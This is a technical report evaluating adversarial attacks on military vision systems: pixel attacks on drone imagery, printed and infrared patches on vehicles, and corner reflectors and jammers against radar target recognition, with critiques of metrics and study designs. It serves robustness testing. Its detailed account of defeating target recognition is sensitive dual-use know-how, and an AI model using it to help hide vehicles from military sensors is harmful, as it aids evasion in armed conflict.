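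Default settings can inflate a score further. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*, the reference page for a free library that includes both attacks, gives Square Attack a default limit of 0.3 and a first square covering 80% of the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues used the same two values on MNIST, where the digits are nearly white on nearly black. On a drone frame, 0.3 allows a shift of about 76 brightness levels, six times the limit they used for photographs. An engineer who kept the default would probably get an alarming score from changes any operator would notice. Boundary Attack's default minimum distance is zero, and that setting only controls when the attack stops early. Mindgard's settings aren't public.

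HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, guidance from a library for testing vision models, recommends reporting the damage against the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. A buyer learns far more from "the model gets 60% of images wrong when the change is limited to 0.02, and 95% at 0.05" than from a single risk score.

A buyer may also have trouble repeating the demonstration. Under an older version of Mindgard's instructions, customers could test any image classifier that returned labels and scores over the web, using one of six fixed sets of images. The closest to military imagery was EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures. A model gives each picture one land-type label, such as forest, highway or river, and does not have to find vehicles. The May 2026 instructions have no section on image classifiers, and Mindgard's *CLI Reference* and *testing via cli*, in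 copies from July and September 2026, cover only tests that send prompts. According to the 2025 post, enterprise customers would get a wider choice of image models and attacks, so the image tests may still be available in the paid product.

### From the score to the battlefield

Suppose a vendor answers all these questions well, and its tool fools a classifier on 80% of a large set of drone images, within a limit of 0.05 and 300 queries per image. An enemy would still be a long way from hiding a truck.

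An attacker first has to get his queries answered. *Closing the Gap* treats that as realistic for cloud services, and Brendel and colleagues tried their attack on one run by Clarifai, an image-recognition company. The attack worked on brand logos and celebrity portraits, though most images had to be changed more than was needed to fool the research models. But a cloud service can defend itself by watching for sequences of similar queries, as a defence in *Mind the Gap* (2025) does.

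Brendel and colleagues also name autonomous cars as a target. An attacker can buy a car and test it in a garage for as long as he likes, but he can't buy a military drone. If he captures one, he can query it without limit, though a white-box attack on the extracted model would need far less computation. Either way, an attack developed in his workshop would still have to work on another drone viewing a new scene.

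Running the attack live is harder still. With a camera delivering 30 frames a second and one query per frame, the 73 queries Square Attack needed on average against ResNet-50 would take about 2.4 seconds. Three thousand queries would take 100 seconds, and Boundary Attack's 1.2 million would take 11 hours. Each attack also works on a fixed picture, while the drone's view changes with every frame.

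The enemy also cannot edit pixels from the ground. In a frame 640 pixels wide that covers 200 metres, one pixel covers about 31 centimetres. To reproduce Square Attack's opening stripes, the enemy would have to lay stripes 31 centimetres wide across the entire scene and keep them lined up with the camera's pixels as the drone flew. Changing only the truck would be a different attack, called a patch, and a score for edits to the whole frame is not evidence that a patch works.

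The detector outputs boxes, but Square Attack's margin compares one correct class with all the others, so the tester must write a new rule. For example, the attack might count as successful when no "truck" box with a confidence above 0.5 shares enough area with the marked truck. A competent engineer could do this, since the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lets users replace both the margin and the test for success in Square Attack. Boundary Attack still has the problem described earlier, since a frame of pure noise presumably has no truck for the detector to find. The rule would also have to change with the attacker's aim, since HEART's *Attack Types* covers attacks that add objects as well as attacks that hide them.

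Video makes the score even harder to interpret. If an attack hid the truck in 80% of frames and the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it for a full second, or 30 frames in a row, would be about 0.1%. If the model made the same mistake throughout the scene, the chance could be as high as 80%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true chance lies somewhere between, and a score from separate images isn't enough to determine where. A tracker that keeps following the truck through short gaps in detection would further help the defender.

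### Why run these attacks at all?

A developer has good reasons to use these attacks even if no enemy ever could. They are quick to run. At 73 queries per image, testing 1,000 images takes 73,000 queries, or about 12 minutes for a model that answers 100 a second. They also work without access to the model's internals, which helps a buyer whose supplier won't share them.

Digital attack scores can rank versions of a model if the images, the limit and the number of queries stay the same. If a retrained classifier fails on 70% of images at a limit where the old one failed on 40%, the team has a reason to investigate before release. Mindgard's older tool could flag this automatically by returning an error to the customer's build system when a risk score passed a chosen threshold.

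But one attack isn't enough for a ranking. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) stresses that a model's robustness can vary greatly with the type of attack and the size of the permitted change. RobustBench, a public benchmark, therefore uses a set of attacks called AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several attacks on one MNIST classifier with an L2 limit of 2.5. The classifier was still 94.9% accurate under SignHunter, a rival black-box method, and 36.0% accurate under projected gradient descent with 100 random restarts, but only 2.4% accurate under Square Attack.

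A low score from one attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. A high score at a stated limit on changes to the image is much stronger evidence of weakness, because each success is an actual image, close to the original, that the model gets wrong.

Square Attack did better in that case because of gradient masking. Some training methods flatten or distort the gradient that white-box attacks follow, so those attacks fail even though small harmful changes exist. Defensive distillation, an early defence, had this effect. Brendel and colleagues found that a simple gradient attack failed completely against a distilled MNIST classifier, while Boundary Attack fooled it with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool the ordinary classifier (0.0042 against 0.0036). A developer who had run only the gradient attack would have thought the defence worked.

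The main dispute is whether this kind of fragility predicts trouble in the field. A model that fails when a few faint squares are added to an image could plausibly also perform poorly with a printed pattern or a dusty lens. But neither paper tests this, and a model that does well within these limits could still fail against a bright patch that exceeds all of them. A buyer with several versions of a detector could check by ranking them on the digital attack and again on printed patterns, then comparing the two rankings.

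An intruder who has reached the link between the camera and the model can change pixels directly, so he could deliver a digital attack. He would still need to alter frames as fast as they arrive, and he would need either the model's outputs or a good copy of the model to work on beforehand. He could also freeze the video or paste empty road over the truck, but with a faint perturbation, an operator watching the same video would see nothing wrong. For a system with a person at the screen, the useful score is therefore the score for changes too small for that person to notice. If the receiver checks a cryptographic signature on every frame, it can reject altered frames before they reach the model, so a high attack score matters much less.

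## Do attack patterns still work when printed and seen from the air?

Researchers have tested printed patches on vehicles by filming from a balcony and from drones, and by photographing scale models. In some tests the patches greatly reduced the detector's confidence, while in others they had no effect in any frame. Much of the difference seems to depend on how well the attacker could predict the camera's view. Some of the reported effect may also come from placing an object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern.

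### How researchers make and test a patch

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, describe a typical procedure. Their software pastes a random pattern onto the cars in a set of aerial photographs, runs the detector, and adjusts the pattern to reduce a total with three parts:

L(P) = max(S) + δ × NPS(P) + γ × TV(P)

P is the patch, and max(S) is the highest objectness score in the image. Objectness is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a box contains an object. NPS, the non-printability score, sums the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest printable colour. TV, or total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle that printing and distance would blur. δ and γ weight the two penalties.

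The software repeats this many times while varying how the patch appears, which is the expectation over transformation described earlier. Du and colleagues rotate the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, vary its size slightly, and change its brightness and contrast. An evaluator needs to know these ranges because a patch trained for one height won't necessarily work against a drone flying at twice that height.

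The researchers then print the patch, put it in place, film it from above and run the detector on the video. They film the same vehicles without the patch for comparison. A careful test also includes a size-matched control, an object of the same size without the attack pattern.

A patch can fail because of the attacker's settings rather than the detector's strength. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the smoothness weight γ and pasted the resulting patches into photographs. Objectness fell by 33% with no smoothness penalty, 81% with a weight of 1, and 47% with a weight of 40, which made the patch almost a single colour. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, had a similar problem with one model. Their patch fooled it on only 0.5% of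 vehicles, but the rate rose to 5.9% after they corrected their optimisation software.

### One filmed experiment in two papers

Du and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They had white-box access and trained each patch on photographs of the site where they would later test it. One site was a side street seen from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and the other was a car park seen from a drone at 60 metres. They used either a 1.19 by 0.84 metre patch on the car's roof or three printed strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide.

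Woo and Lee used the same type of detector, the same formula and the same two sites. In their digital tests, the strips around the car worked best, reducing objectness by an average of 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for the roof patch. In the physical results for the side street, the roof patch worked better than the strips. It reduced objectness to between 0.197 and 0.343 of its normal level, while the strips reduced it to 0.429 for one car and only to 0.748 for another.

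These physical results come from the earlier experiment by Du and colleagues. Woo and Lee's table credits them, and its 11 values and frame totals match the earlier paper's exactly. A buyer who cited both papers as independent confirmation would be counting one experiment twice. Woo and Lee's digital results are new and agree well with the earlier digital results, in which the strips reduced objectness by 81.4% and the roof patch reduced it by 71.2%.

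The range of 0.197 to 0.343 also excludes the car park results. There, the roof patch lowered objectness to 0.208 of normal on a blue car, 0.509 on a grey one and 0.746 on a white one. The white car's ratio on the side street was 0.285, and it was parked in the sun in both places. The camera was 20 metres higher in the car park, but the scene and the patch were different too, so height may not fully explain the difference.

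The digital 85.51% and the physical 0.197 can't be compared directly because they are different measures. The digital figure is the average objectness reduction rate, which is (s − ŝ) / s averaged over all cars, where s is a car's score without the patch and ŝ is its score with it. This requires the same image with and without the patch. The physical figure is the objectness score ratio, which is the average score in the video with the patch divided by the average score in a separate video without it. A strong attack produces a high reduction rate but a low ratio.

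Subtracting the ratio from 1 doesn't make the two measures comparable. Suppose a patch lowers one car's score from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves another's at 0.5. The average reduction is 44%, but the ratio is 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43, and subtracting it from 1 gives 57%. Any change in sunlight or viewing angle between the two videos also affects the ratio.

Neither measure counts missed vehicles. A vehicle's box can stay on the operator's screen after a large fall in confidence or disappear after a small one. For example, if the detector reports only boxes that score at least 0.5, an 18% reduction from 0.55 to 0.45 removes a car's box.

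Placements can still be compared fairly within each measure. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch did better outdoors because it moves with the car and stays aligned with it, while small errors in placement or viewing angle disturb the strips. That is plausible, but the strips were physically tested only on two parked cars in sunlight. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* that patterns placed around a target without covering it work well in real scenes and against several aerial detectors. The roof is therefore not always the best place for a patch, but the ranking of placements in digital tests can change outdoors.

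### What would any object of that size do?

A roof patch hides part of the car, which can confuse a detector whatever the pattern. Woo and Lee measured this effect digitally with random patterns of the same size. Without a patch, the detector's average precision was 56.2%. The attack pattern on the roof lowered it to 6.0%, and a random pattern lowered it to 20.0%, so the random pattern alone produced about 36 of the 50 points lost. On the objectness measure, the random pattern accounted for 29 of the 73 points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the attack patterns, which is true of objectness but not of the roof patch's effect on average precision.

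The choice of measure also affects Woo and Lee's other conclusions. Even in the digital test, the roof patch left average precision slightly lower than the strips did (6.0% against 7.5%). They also conclude that adding simulated rain, fog and snow during training didn't help, because patches trained that way reduced objectness less, but those patches lowered average precision more in all three placements.

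Du and colleagues tested random patterns digitally but didn't film any. This probably matters little for the side street, where the printed roof patch cut the score by 66% to 80% and a random pattern cut it by only 29% digitally. In the car park, a random pattern cut the score by 51% digitally, while the printed attack patch cut it by 49% on the grey car and 25% on the white one. The two measures differ, so this comparison is rough, but an ordinary sheet of paper might have lowered the scores for those two cars as much as the attack patch did.

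Shrestha and colleagues include a size-matched control for every simulated attack rate. They also tested their printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than requested. They then made two patches with the same settings, except that one used only colours the printer could produce and the other used a standard digital set.

The study tested both patches on 2,534 simulated aerial views of three vehicles, from heights of 19 to 63 metres. The thirteen victim conditions were ten models and an eleventh run with three different text prompts. The control was an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. The main measure, net attack success, is the success rate with the attack pattern minus the rate with the control, counting only vehicles that the model had found without a patch.

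No detector's net rate exceeded 2.6 percentage points. The attack patterns made the four detectors miss between 2.9% and 6.8% of vehicles, but the control, a cargo marking, made them miss between 1.1% and 4.9%. The FCOS detector missed 5.3% of vehicles with the patch in printable colours and 4.9% with the control. A vendor that published only the 5.3% would overstate its attack's effect, because an ordinary marking could cause nearly as many misses.

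These low figures are not an upper limit on what a patch can do to a detector. Shrestha and colleagues designed each patch to fool two models at once, only one of which was a detector. They trained the patches on views from almost straight above but tested them at angles of up to 70 degrees. A patch made for one detector at one site, as in Du and colleagues' experiment, should do better.

The patches did more damage to segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The highest net rate was +0.596, although that model had found only 27% of the vehicles to begin with. Limiting the patch to printable colours made the attack stronger on three of the six standard segmentation models and weaker on two of the four detectors. A tester therefore can't adjust a digital score for printing by subtracting a fixed percentage.

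An object on the roof can even help a segmentation model. One model often missed much of a box truck's plain body, and adding a grey square to the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96% of the views.

### How much detail reaches the camera?

Shrestha and colleagues designed a patch 2 metres wide. Each pixel in their reference view covers 0.056 metres of ground, so the patch spans about 36 pixels. Their digital design is 256 dots across, so about seven dots fall within the width of each camera pixel, and the camera averages them into one colour. A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per repeat, one light and one dark, so stripes that repeat more often than about every 11 centimetres disappear.

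Preprocessing can remove much more. In the earlier example of a frame shrunk to 640 pixels across, the whole patch would span only about six pixels. A tool that pastes its pattern into the frame after this step gives the attacker detail that the real system would have discarded.

Distance had a large effect in the simulation. Against one segmentation model, the patch succeeded on 69% of vehicles seen from nearly straight above at 19 to 30 metres, but on only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29% at viewing angles within 10 degrees of vertical to zero at angles beyond 60 degrees. Time of day mattered much less.

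Scale may also explain the clearest failure outdoors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) printed patches about 1.2 metres square and put them on the roof of a Jeep and beside its route through the California desert. They filmed from a drone, shooting most of the 22 videos from a height of 400 feet (about 120 metres). They ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on the footage and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

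They checked several possible causes. The printed patches produced false detections in close-up phone pictures, so printing hadn't destroyed them. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the scenery wasn't preventing the effect. But in a digital test, shrinking a patch or its background to 89.5% of the original size removed the effect. The change of scale outdoors was far greater. One patch spanned the equivalent of 48 metres of ground in its satellite training images, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet.

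The attack was weaker than Du and colleagues' attack. Hartnett and colleagues varied the patch's size during training for only one of their eight patches, and doing so didn't help. Their patches also had a different aim, which was to create false boxes and draw the detector away from real objects. In one digital test, average precision fell from 0.71 to 0.02, but average recall, which reflects how many of the marked vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The Jeep-sized target still appeared on the screen among the false alarms, though a buyer who saw only the precision figures would probably think the patch had hidden it.

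Hartnett and colleagues conclude that people may be overstating the real-world threat. Their experiment supports that for an attacker who can't predict the height or the camera, but Du and colleagues show that the threat can be greater when he can predict them. A real enemy probably falls between the two. He might know a drone's usual altitude and have captured its detector, but he can't choose the flight path. The two experiments also differ in detector, attack, height and scenery, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military, developed a method for evaluating patches and the factors that affect their success (*Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, 2021).

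### A failure to detect an effect

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their patch but tested it on die-cast model vehicles. A model photographed from a proportionally shorter distance covers the same number of pixels as a full-size vehicle seen from the air. They took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the patch and one without, and 21 of the pairs matched heights within the simulated range. In those 21 pairs, the detector found the vehicle in every photograph, with or without the patch.

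A patch with a true success rate above zero can still fail in all 21 attempts. If the rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5% when p is 0.133. Shrestha and colleagues therefore give 0.133 as the upper bound, with 95% confidence. Their simulation had predicted a rate of 0.121 for views from almost straight above. At that rate, 21 straight failures would happen about 7% of the time, so the test can't distinguish a patch that doesn't work from one that works as well as the simulation predicted.

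The session produced one success, in a photograph taken from the equivalent of a height below the simulated range. The vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. This fits the pattern of stronger effects at close range, though one case isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Shrestha and colleagues make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors, where paint, haze and the drone's movement could change the result.

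| Study | View | Detector | Result with printed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Balcony at 40 m and drone at 60 m; real cars | YOLOv3 | Roof patch lowered objectness to 0.197–0.746 of normal |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Drone, mostly at about 120 m; real Jeep | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | No frame in which a patch worked |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Scaled equivalent of about 21–49 m; model vehicles | RetinaNet | 0 successes in 21 pairs; upper bound 0.133 |

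### Infrared cameras and newer detectors

A thermal camera records the heat a surface gives off, so an attacker must consider materials as well as colours. A surface radiates power per square metre of j = εσT⁴, where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, a property of the material between 0 and 1. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) builds patches from materials with different emissivities. Polished aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and industrial ceramic about 0.90, so at the same temperature the ceramic radiates six times as much power. That ratio is the same on hot and cold days, and a coating can change the metal's visible colour.

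Huang and colleagues report that their patches fool detectors that combine visible and infrared images, but they tested the patches in simulation. Shiny metal also reflects heat from its surroundings, which weakens the infrared contrast. Huang and colleagues argue that the vehicle's own radiation dominates as long as the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings, but a truck that has stood overnight with its engine off may not be.

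Ordinary objects can also fool infrared detectors fairly often. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes an emissivity patch that succeeded in 81% of attempts against YOLOv5, a later detector in the same family as YOLOv3. Its success rate was 41% higher than that of a plain black patch of the same size. The optimised design clearly helped, but if that comparison used the same 81% result, the black patch's success rate was at least about half as high.

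Two other studies tested infrared patches on real targets. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 92.59% success rate in physical tests with cold patches, which use smooth, broad shapes instead of fine texture. Broad shapes should survive a loss of resolution better, but the targets were pedestrians, not vehicles seen from the air. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a printed patch on a real car that exploits how different colours appear in infrared. Detectors that combine visible and infrared images repeatedly missed the car as the viewing angle changed, even though the attack had only black-box access. The effect varied with physical conditions.

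Results on older detectors don't necessarily hold for newer ones. Du and colleagues note that patches made for YOLOv2 work poorly on YOLOv3, which is better at detecting small objects. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the newer YOLOv8n had a net rate of +0.026 with the standard digital colours and +0.005 with printable ones. The patches hadn't been designed for that detector, however, so an attacker with a captured copy of it might do better. None of the three groups in the table tested a detector newer than YOLOv3 on aerial footage of full-size vehicles.

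### How a purely digital test can mislead

A tool that works only on recorded frames can overstate the risk. It may add colours that no printer can produce or detail too fine for a camera to see from the air. It may also design a new pattern for every frame, as the query-based pixel attacks do, while an enemy has to print one patch that can't change between frames. Shrestha and colleagues compared the two approaches on 24 simulated views. Patches in printable colours, each made for a single view, fooled the segmentation model in all 24, while one printable patch designed for all vehicles and views fooled it in 10.

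The same tool can also leave a buyer exposed to the more dangerous attack. If the tool had tested Du and colleagues' two designs digitally and ranked them by objectness, the strips around the car would have come first. The buyer might then have trained the detector to ignore markings on the ground, even though the roof patch was the greater threat on that street.

Software can avoid some of these errors with little extra work. It can set the patch's size in metres, paste it into the full frame before any resizing, use one patch for the whole video, and repeat the test with a random pattern of the same size. It should count missed vehicles separately from false boxes. The buyer would still need to print and film more than one placement, because the one that works best in digital tests may not work best when printed.

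## Can the tools test models that read radar?

An engineer can save a radar image as an ordinary greyscale picture. Software that attacks image classifiers will then run on it, and the attack will often succeed. But the result is meaningful only if an object or a transmitter could make a real radar produce the altered picture.

### From echoes to a picture

A synthetic aperture radar builds its image by computation. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates this process for an airborne radar.

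1. The aircraft flies a straight line and transmits a series of identical chirps, pulses whose frequency rises steadily.
2. An object at distance r returns each pulse after a delay of 2r/c, where c is the speed of light.
3. The receiver records the echoes as complex numbers, which hold both amplitude (the strength of the wave) and phase (its position in its cycle). The samples from one pulse form one line of a table, and the next pulse adds another line.
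4. An algorithm combines the whole table into a complex-valued image.
5. The software discards the phase and keeps the amplitude, which gives the picture that the classifier reads.

Phase is very sensitive to distance. At 9.6 GHz, the frequency in this simulation, the wavelength is about 3.1 centimetres. The wave travels out and back, so moving a small reflector 8 millimetres further away reverses the sign of its contribution to the image. A pixel 30 centimetres across usually contains many small surfaces, and their echoes reinforce or cancel one another almost at random. This produces speckle, a grainy texture that covers even a uniform field.

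The image also changes greatly with the viewing angle. Only surfaces that face the radar return a strong echo, and the vehicle casts a shadow where the radar waves don't reach. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested a classifier of 40 civilian vehicles at different depression angles, the angles at which the radar looks down. Accuracy was 83% to 89% when the training and test angles were the same. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Training on more angles didn't help when the total amount of data stayed the same.

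### What a pixel attack does to a radar picture

Researchers often work with radar images that have been converted to ordinary picture files. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), for example, used an official tool to turn radar images into JPEG files, with amplitudes scaled from 0 to 255. Attack software can change any pixel in such a file independently, but a real echo can't change one pixel alone. Even a tiny bright object spreads into the neighbouring pixels in a fixed pattern of fainter spots called side lobes. To darken a pixel, an attacker would need absorbing material or a signal timed to cancel the echo. To brighten a pixel in the shadow, the attacker would need to reflect radar waves from a place the waves don't reach.

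Because the saved picture lacks phase, it is also impossible to calculate from it exactly how adding a reflector would change a pixel. Suppose a truck's echo has an amplitude of 0.4 in one pixel, and a reflector there would return 0.3 on its own. Together they could produce any amplitude from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on their phases.

In *An Active Jammer-based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude that a real radar could not generate the images that purely digital attacks produce. In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) criticise even attacks that model how objects scatter radar waves if they skip the imaging process, and call the results "pseudo physics adversarial examples".

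Routine processing also removes many pixel attacks. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) attacked eight networks using altered versions of 1,000 radar images that all eight had classified correctly. They then smoothed the attacked images with two common filters and measured how often the networks were still wrong.

| Attack | No filter | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
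|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 42.4% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| DeepFool | 96.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Speckle-variant attack | 80.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| One simulated scattering object | 53.7% | 43.0% | 40.1% |

A buyer whose radar software already smooths its images could therefore get a very high score from DeepFool for a weakness that the deployed system barely has. The speckle-variant attack is the exception, because it spreads its changes over neighbouring pixels and they survive the filters. A physical attack would have to survive them too, but that is far from sufficient, and the speckle-variant attack still edits pixels without specifying any object that would cause the change.

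### Attacks built from scattering points

Peng and colleagues' own attack starts with the object instead of the pixel. A vehicle's radar echo is roughly the sum of the echoes from a limited number of scattering points, such as corners, edges and curved surfaces. For a compact object, leaving out one minor term, the echo at frequency f and angle φ is

E(f, φ) = A × (jf/f_c)^α × exp(−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ))

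A is the strength of the echo, x and y are the object's position, f_c is the radar's centre frequency, and j is the square root of −1. The exponent α depends on the object's shape. It is 0 for a sphere and 1 for a trihedral corner reflector, which is three metal plates that meet at right angles and send the wave back towards its source. The last factor is the phase.

The software starts with 100 random sets of scattering points on the vehicle or in its shadow. It computes their echoes, turns them into images and adds these to the original picture. Then, for up to 90 rounds, it adjusts the points' strength, position and other properties to increase the classifier's error. No added point may be brighter than the brightest part of the vehicle. The method needs white-box access to the classifier.

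Peng and colleagues fooled the eight networks an average of 53.7% of the time with one added point, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. When they designed three points to fool one network and tried them on another, the average fell to 25.7%.

The defence experiment matters most to a buyer. They retrained AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, on images altered by a pixel attack called projected gradient descent, as a team might do after a poor result from an enterprise tool. Accuracy under that attack rose from 41.9% to 86.5%. But against an attack using three scattering points, the retrained network was only 10.9% accurate, barely above the original's 8.1%. Training on scattering points instead raised accuracy against them to 46.3% but reduced accuracy under the pixel attack to 13.4%. A tool that ran only the pixel attack would have ranked these two defences in the wrong order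 for anyone worried about metal objects on a tank.

Lemeire and colleagues object, though, that the method can place added points in the shadow, where nothing reflects, so some of them could not exist. Peng and colleagues also appear to add amplitudes directly, so that amplitudes of 0.4 and 0.3 always sum to 0.7. They justify this by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but that linearity applies to the complex values, before the software discards the phase.

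Lemeire and colleagues model real hardware more closely. Their attacker puts four corner reflectors, each with plates 30 centimetres square, on and around a vehicle. Each reflects radar strongly across a quarter of the compass, so four facing different ways cover every direction. The software traces up to three bounces inside each reflector and passes the echoes through the radar's processing. It searches for the reflector positions and tilts that fool the classifier from the most angles.

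This arrangement fooled AConvNet on 69.1% of the images it had classified correctly. Four reflectors at random positions, with the same coverage, fooled it on 7.4%. The random arrangement serves as a size-matched control, and the gap between the two rates is much wider than it was for the roof patches in aerial photographs. At least in simulation, bright metal near a tank isn't enough to cause the error. Eight well-placed reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%.

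The attack worked much better when the attacker knew the flight path. A single reflector succeeded in up to 99.2% of cases when the attacker knew the viewing angle exactly, but in 47.3% when the angle could be off by as much as 45 degrees. Earlier papers, including Peng and colleagues', assume the attacker knows the exact angle. An enemy could plausibly know it for a satellite, whose orbit is predictable, but would seldom know it for a drone.

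Researchers disagree about how well an attack on radar needs to be hidden. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) treats visibility as a serious problem, because radar images contain so little detail that an effective attack tends to stand out. Lemeire and colleagues think visibility matters less, because people find radar images hard to read and leave the interpretation to software. How much it matters depends on the buyer's procedures. If an analyst checks the radar image for each reported tank, four new bright spots might give the attack away, but an analyst who sees only the labels would miss them.

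### The lack of a field test

According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has yet validated such an attack on a radar in flight, and all published evaluations rely on simulation. Their own evaluation ignores echoes that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle's hull. It also doesn't check whether the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector, so it may overstate the coverage. Their data have no absolute brightness scale, so they had to assume that a reflector beside a tank would be half as bright as the average vehicle's brightest pixel. Their model of the reflector itself is more reliable, since the method behind it agrees well with real measurements.

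Work on transmitters is at a similar stage. Zhou and colleagues add a jammer's signal to the target's echo before the image is formed, and report an average success rate of 90.88% on recorded radar images. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) proposes a weakening pattern that a jammer might produce, and aims it at detectors, which must find the target as well as name it. Both attacks are in principle more realistic than pixel edits, but neither paper's summary mentions a trial with a real jammer.

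*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. The researchers mounted a small commercial radar on a moving stage, scanned ten objects at short range and used a second radar as the hostile transmitter. They then simulated the attacks on the measured data. However, their scores measure how much the image changed, not whether a model still recognised the object. The laboratory conditions were also very different from those of an aircraft five kilometres from its target.

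### The limits of MSTAR

The studies by Peng, Lemeire, Zhou and their colleagues all used MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicle types that DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in the 1990s. The standard test trains a model on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and scores it on images taken at 15 degrees. Peng and colleagues list one serial number for each type, so the training and test images show the same individual vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues report that all the images of a type also come from the same scene.

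Classifiers can exploit the shared background in MSTAR images. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained on these frames identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) had already called the shared background a major flaw in the data. It added that researchers know the test images in advance and can tune their methods to them.

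The attack results still have some value. The same network scored 98.5% with only the vehicle visible, so the vehicle carries plenty of information too. Peng and colleagues also found that a scattering point that started on the vehicle or its shadow fooled the networks more than twice as often as one that started in the background (45.6% against 20.9%).

More seriously, the classifier may not work at all on kinds of scene it wasn't trained on. Shaya repeated his tests on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset that covers five kinds of scene. Accuracy was 96.8% on the scenes used for training and 22.8% on the others. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the others to 30.8%. SARATR-X, a larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, was only 16.8% accurate on the new scenes. Lemeire and colleagues' attack success rate counts only images that the model classifies correctly without an attack.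 On new scenes, the same rate of 69.1% would apply to less than a quarter of the images, and the model would misclassify the rest without any attack.

### Why range changes the strength of an attack

The standard radar equation gives the power of an echo at the receiver as

P_echo = P × G² × λ² × σ / ((4π)³ × R⁴)

P is the transmitted power, G the gain of the radar's antenna, λ the wavelength, R the range, and σ the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects. The wave spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the power falls with the fourth power of range. A jammer's signal makes only one trip:

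P_jam = P_J × G_J × G × λ² / ((4π)² × R²)

P_J and G_J are the jammer's power and antenna gain. If the radar halves its distance to a truck with a jammer beside it, the echo becomes 2⁴ = 16 times stronger and the jammer's signal becomes 2² = 4 times stronger. In decibels, these gains are 10 × log₁₀(16), or about 12 dB, and 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 dB. The jammer's signal therefore weakens by about 6 dB relative to the echo. If the jammer's signal is four times as strong as the echo at 20 kilometres, the two are equal at 10 kilometres, and the echo is four times as strong at 5 kilometres.

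The perturbation limits in digital tests don't account for this. Suppose a tester scales each picture so that the truck's brightest pixel is 1, and limits changes to 0.05. Amplitude varies with the square root of power, so a jammer that adds a false spot of 0.05 at 10 kilometres would add 0.10 at 20 kilometres and 0.025 at 5, other things being equal. A single limit therefore represents one jammer at one distance. The processing that forms the image also strengthens some signals more than others, so the brightness of the false spot depends on the jammer's waveform as well as its power.

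When Peng and colleagues raised the maximum strength of a single scattering point by 1.5 dB, success on 100 images rose from 45.6% to 79.3%. One reason is that the software rescales each picture to its brightest point, so a very bright object dims the vehicle. But points that the software had already optimised became less effective when Peng and colleagues made them either stronger or weaker.

Unlike a jammer's signal, the echo from a corner reflector on the truck weakens with the fourth power of range. The truck's own echo weakens at the same rate, so the reflector's relative strength is the same at any distance. It depends instead on the reflector's size and the viewing angle. Doubling the length of the reflector's sides makes its peak echo 16 times stronger.

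### Doppler signatures and tracks

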